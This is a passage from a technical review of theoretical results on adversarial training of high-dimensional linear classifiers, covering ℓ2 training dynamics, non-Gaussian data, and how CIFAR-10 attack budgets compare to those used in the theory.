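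The restriction is stricter than necessary, because an attack can change the teacher's score a little without changing the label. The true vulnerability to label-preserving attacks lies between the two measures. The restriction also requires knowing w*, so it can't be used directly on photographs.

The paper also covers a learner that receives only transformed features, which can outnumber the dimensions of the underlying data. Extra features can make the classifier more or less vulnerable, depending on the error measure, and the trend can reverse when there are very many features.

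### Following the training itself

These results describe the classifier at the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) tracks stochastic gradient descent throughout training on Gaussian data, with a new example at each step. As d grows, the robust risk follows a curve given by a system of differential equations. For least squares with a single Gaussian class and no label noise, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the robust optimum, although some constant rates do guarantee this when there is no adversary.

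This result is for ℓ2 attacks. The equations track quadratic quantities such as ‖w‖₂², which determine the damage an ℓ2 adversary can do. The damage from an ℓ∞ adversary depends on ‖w‖₁, which is not quadratic, so an ℓ∞ version would need a different method.

### Beyond Gaussian data

Simulations with 200 to 1,000 features match the predicted curves closely, but most use data from the same Gaussian models as the theory. When Taheri and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in each feature with a random choice between +1 and −1, the errors stayed on the predicted curves. They conjecture that the same formulas hold for a broad family of distributions without heavy tails.

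This is to be expected for dense weights, because the score is a sum of many small contributions and is close to normal whatever the distributions of the individual features. The argument is weaker for the sparse classifiers that do best under strong ℓ∞ attacks when data are scarce, because their scores depend on only a few features, so the shape of their distributions matters.

There is less evidence from real images. Tanner and colleagues report that defending different directions has similar effects on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. A uniform defence worked well there, as did one that gave more protection to directions in which the images vary less. This supports the qualitative pattern for ellipsoidal attacks, but matching a pattern is a weaker test than predicting the error itself.

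The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is also, after scaling, far larger than the budgets in these ℓ∞ experiments. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. With 3,072 features, that is a scaled budget of about 7, compared with 0.2 to 1 in most of the examples above. The conversion is rough because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, while the ℓ∞ curves assume independent features.
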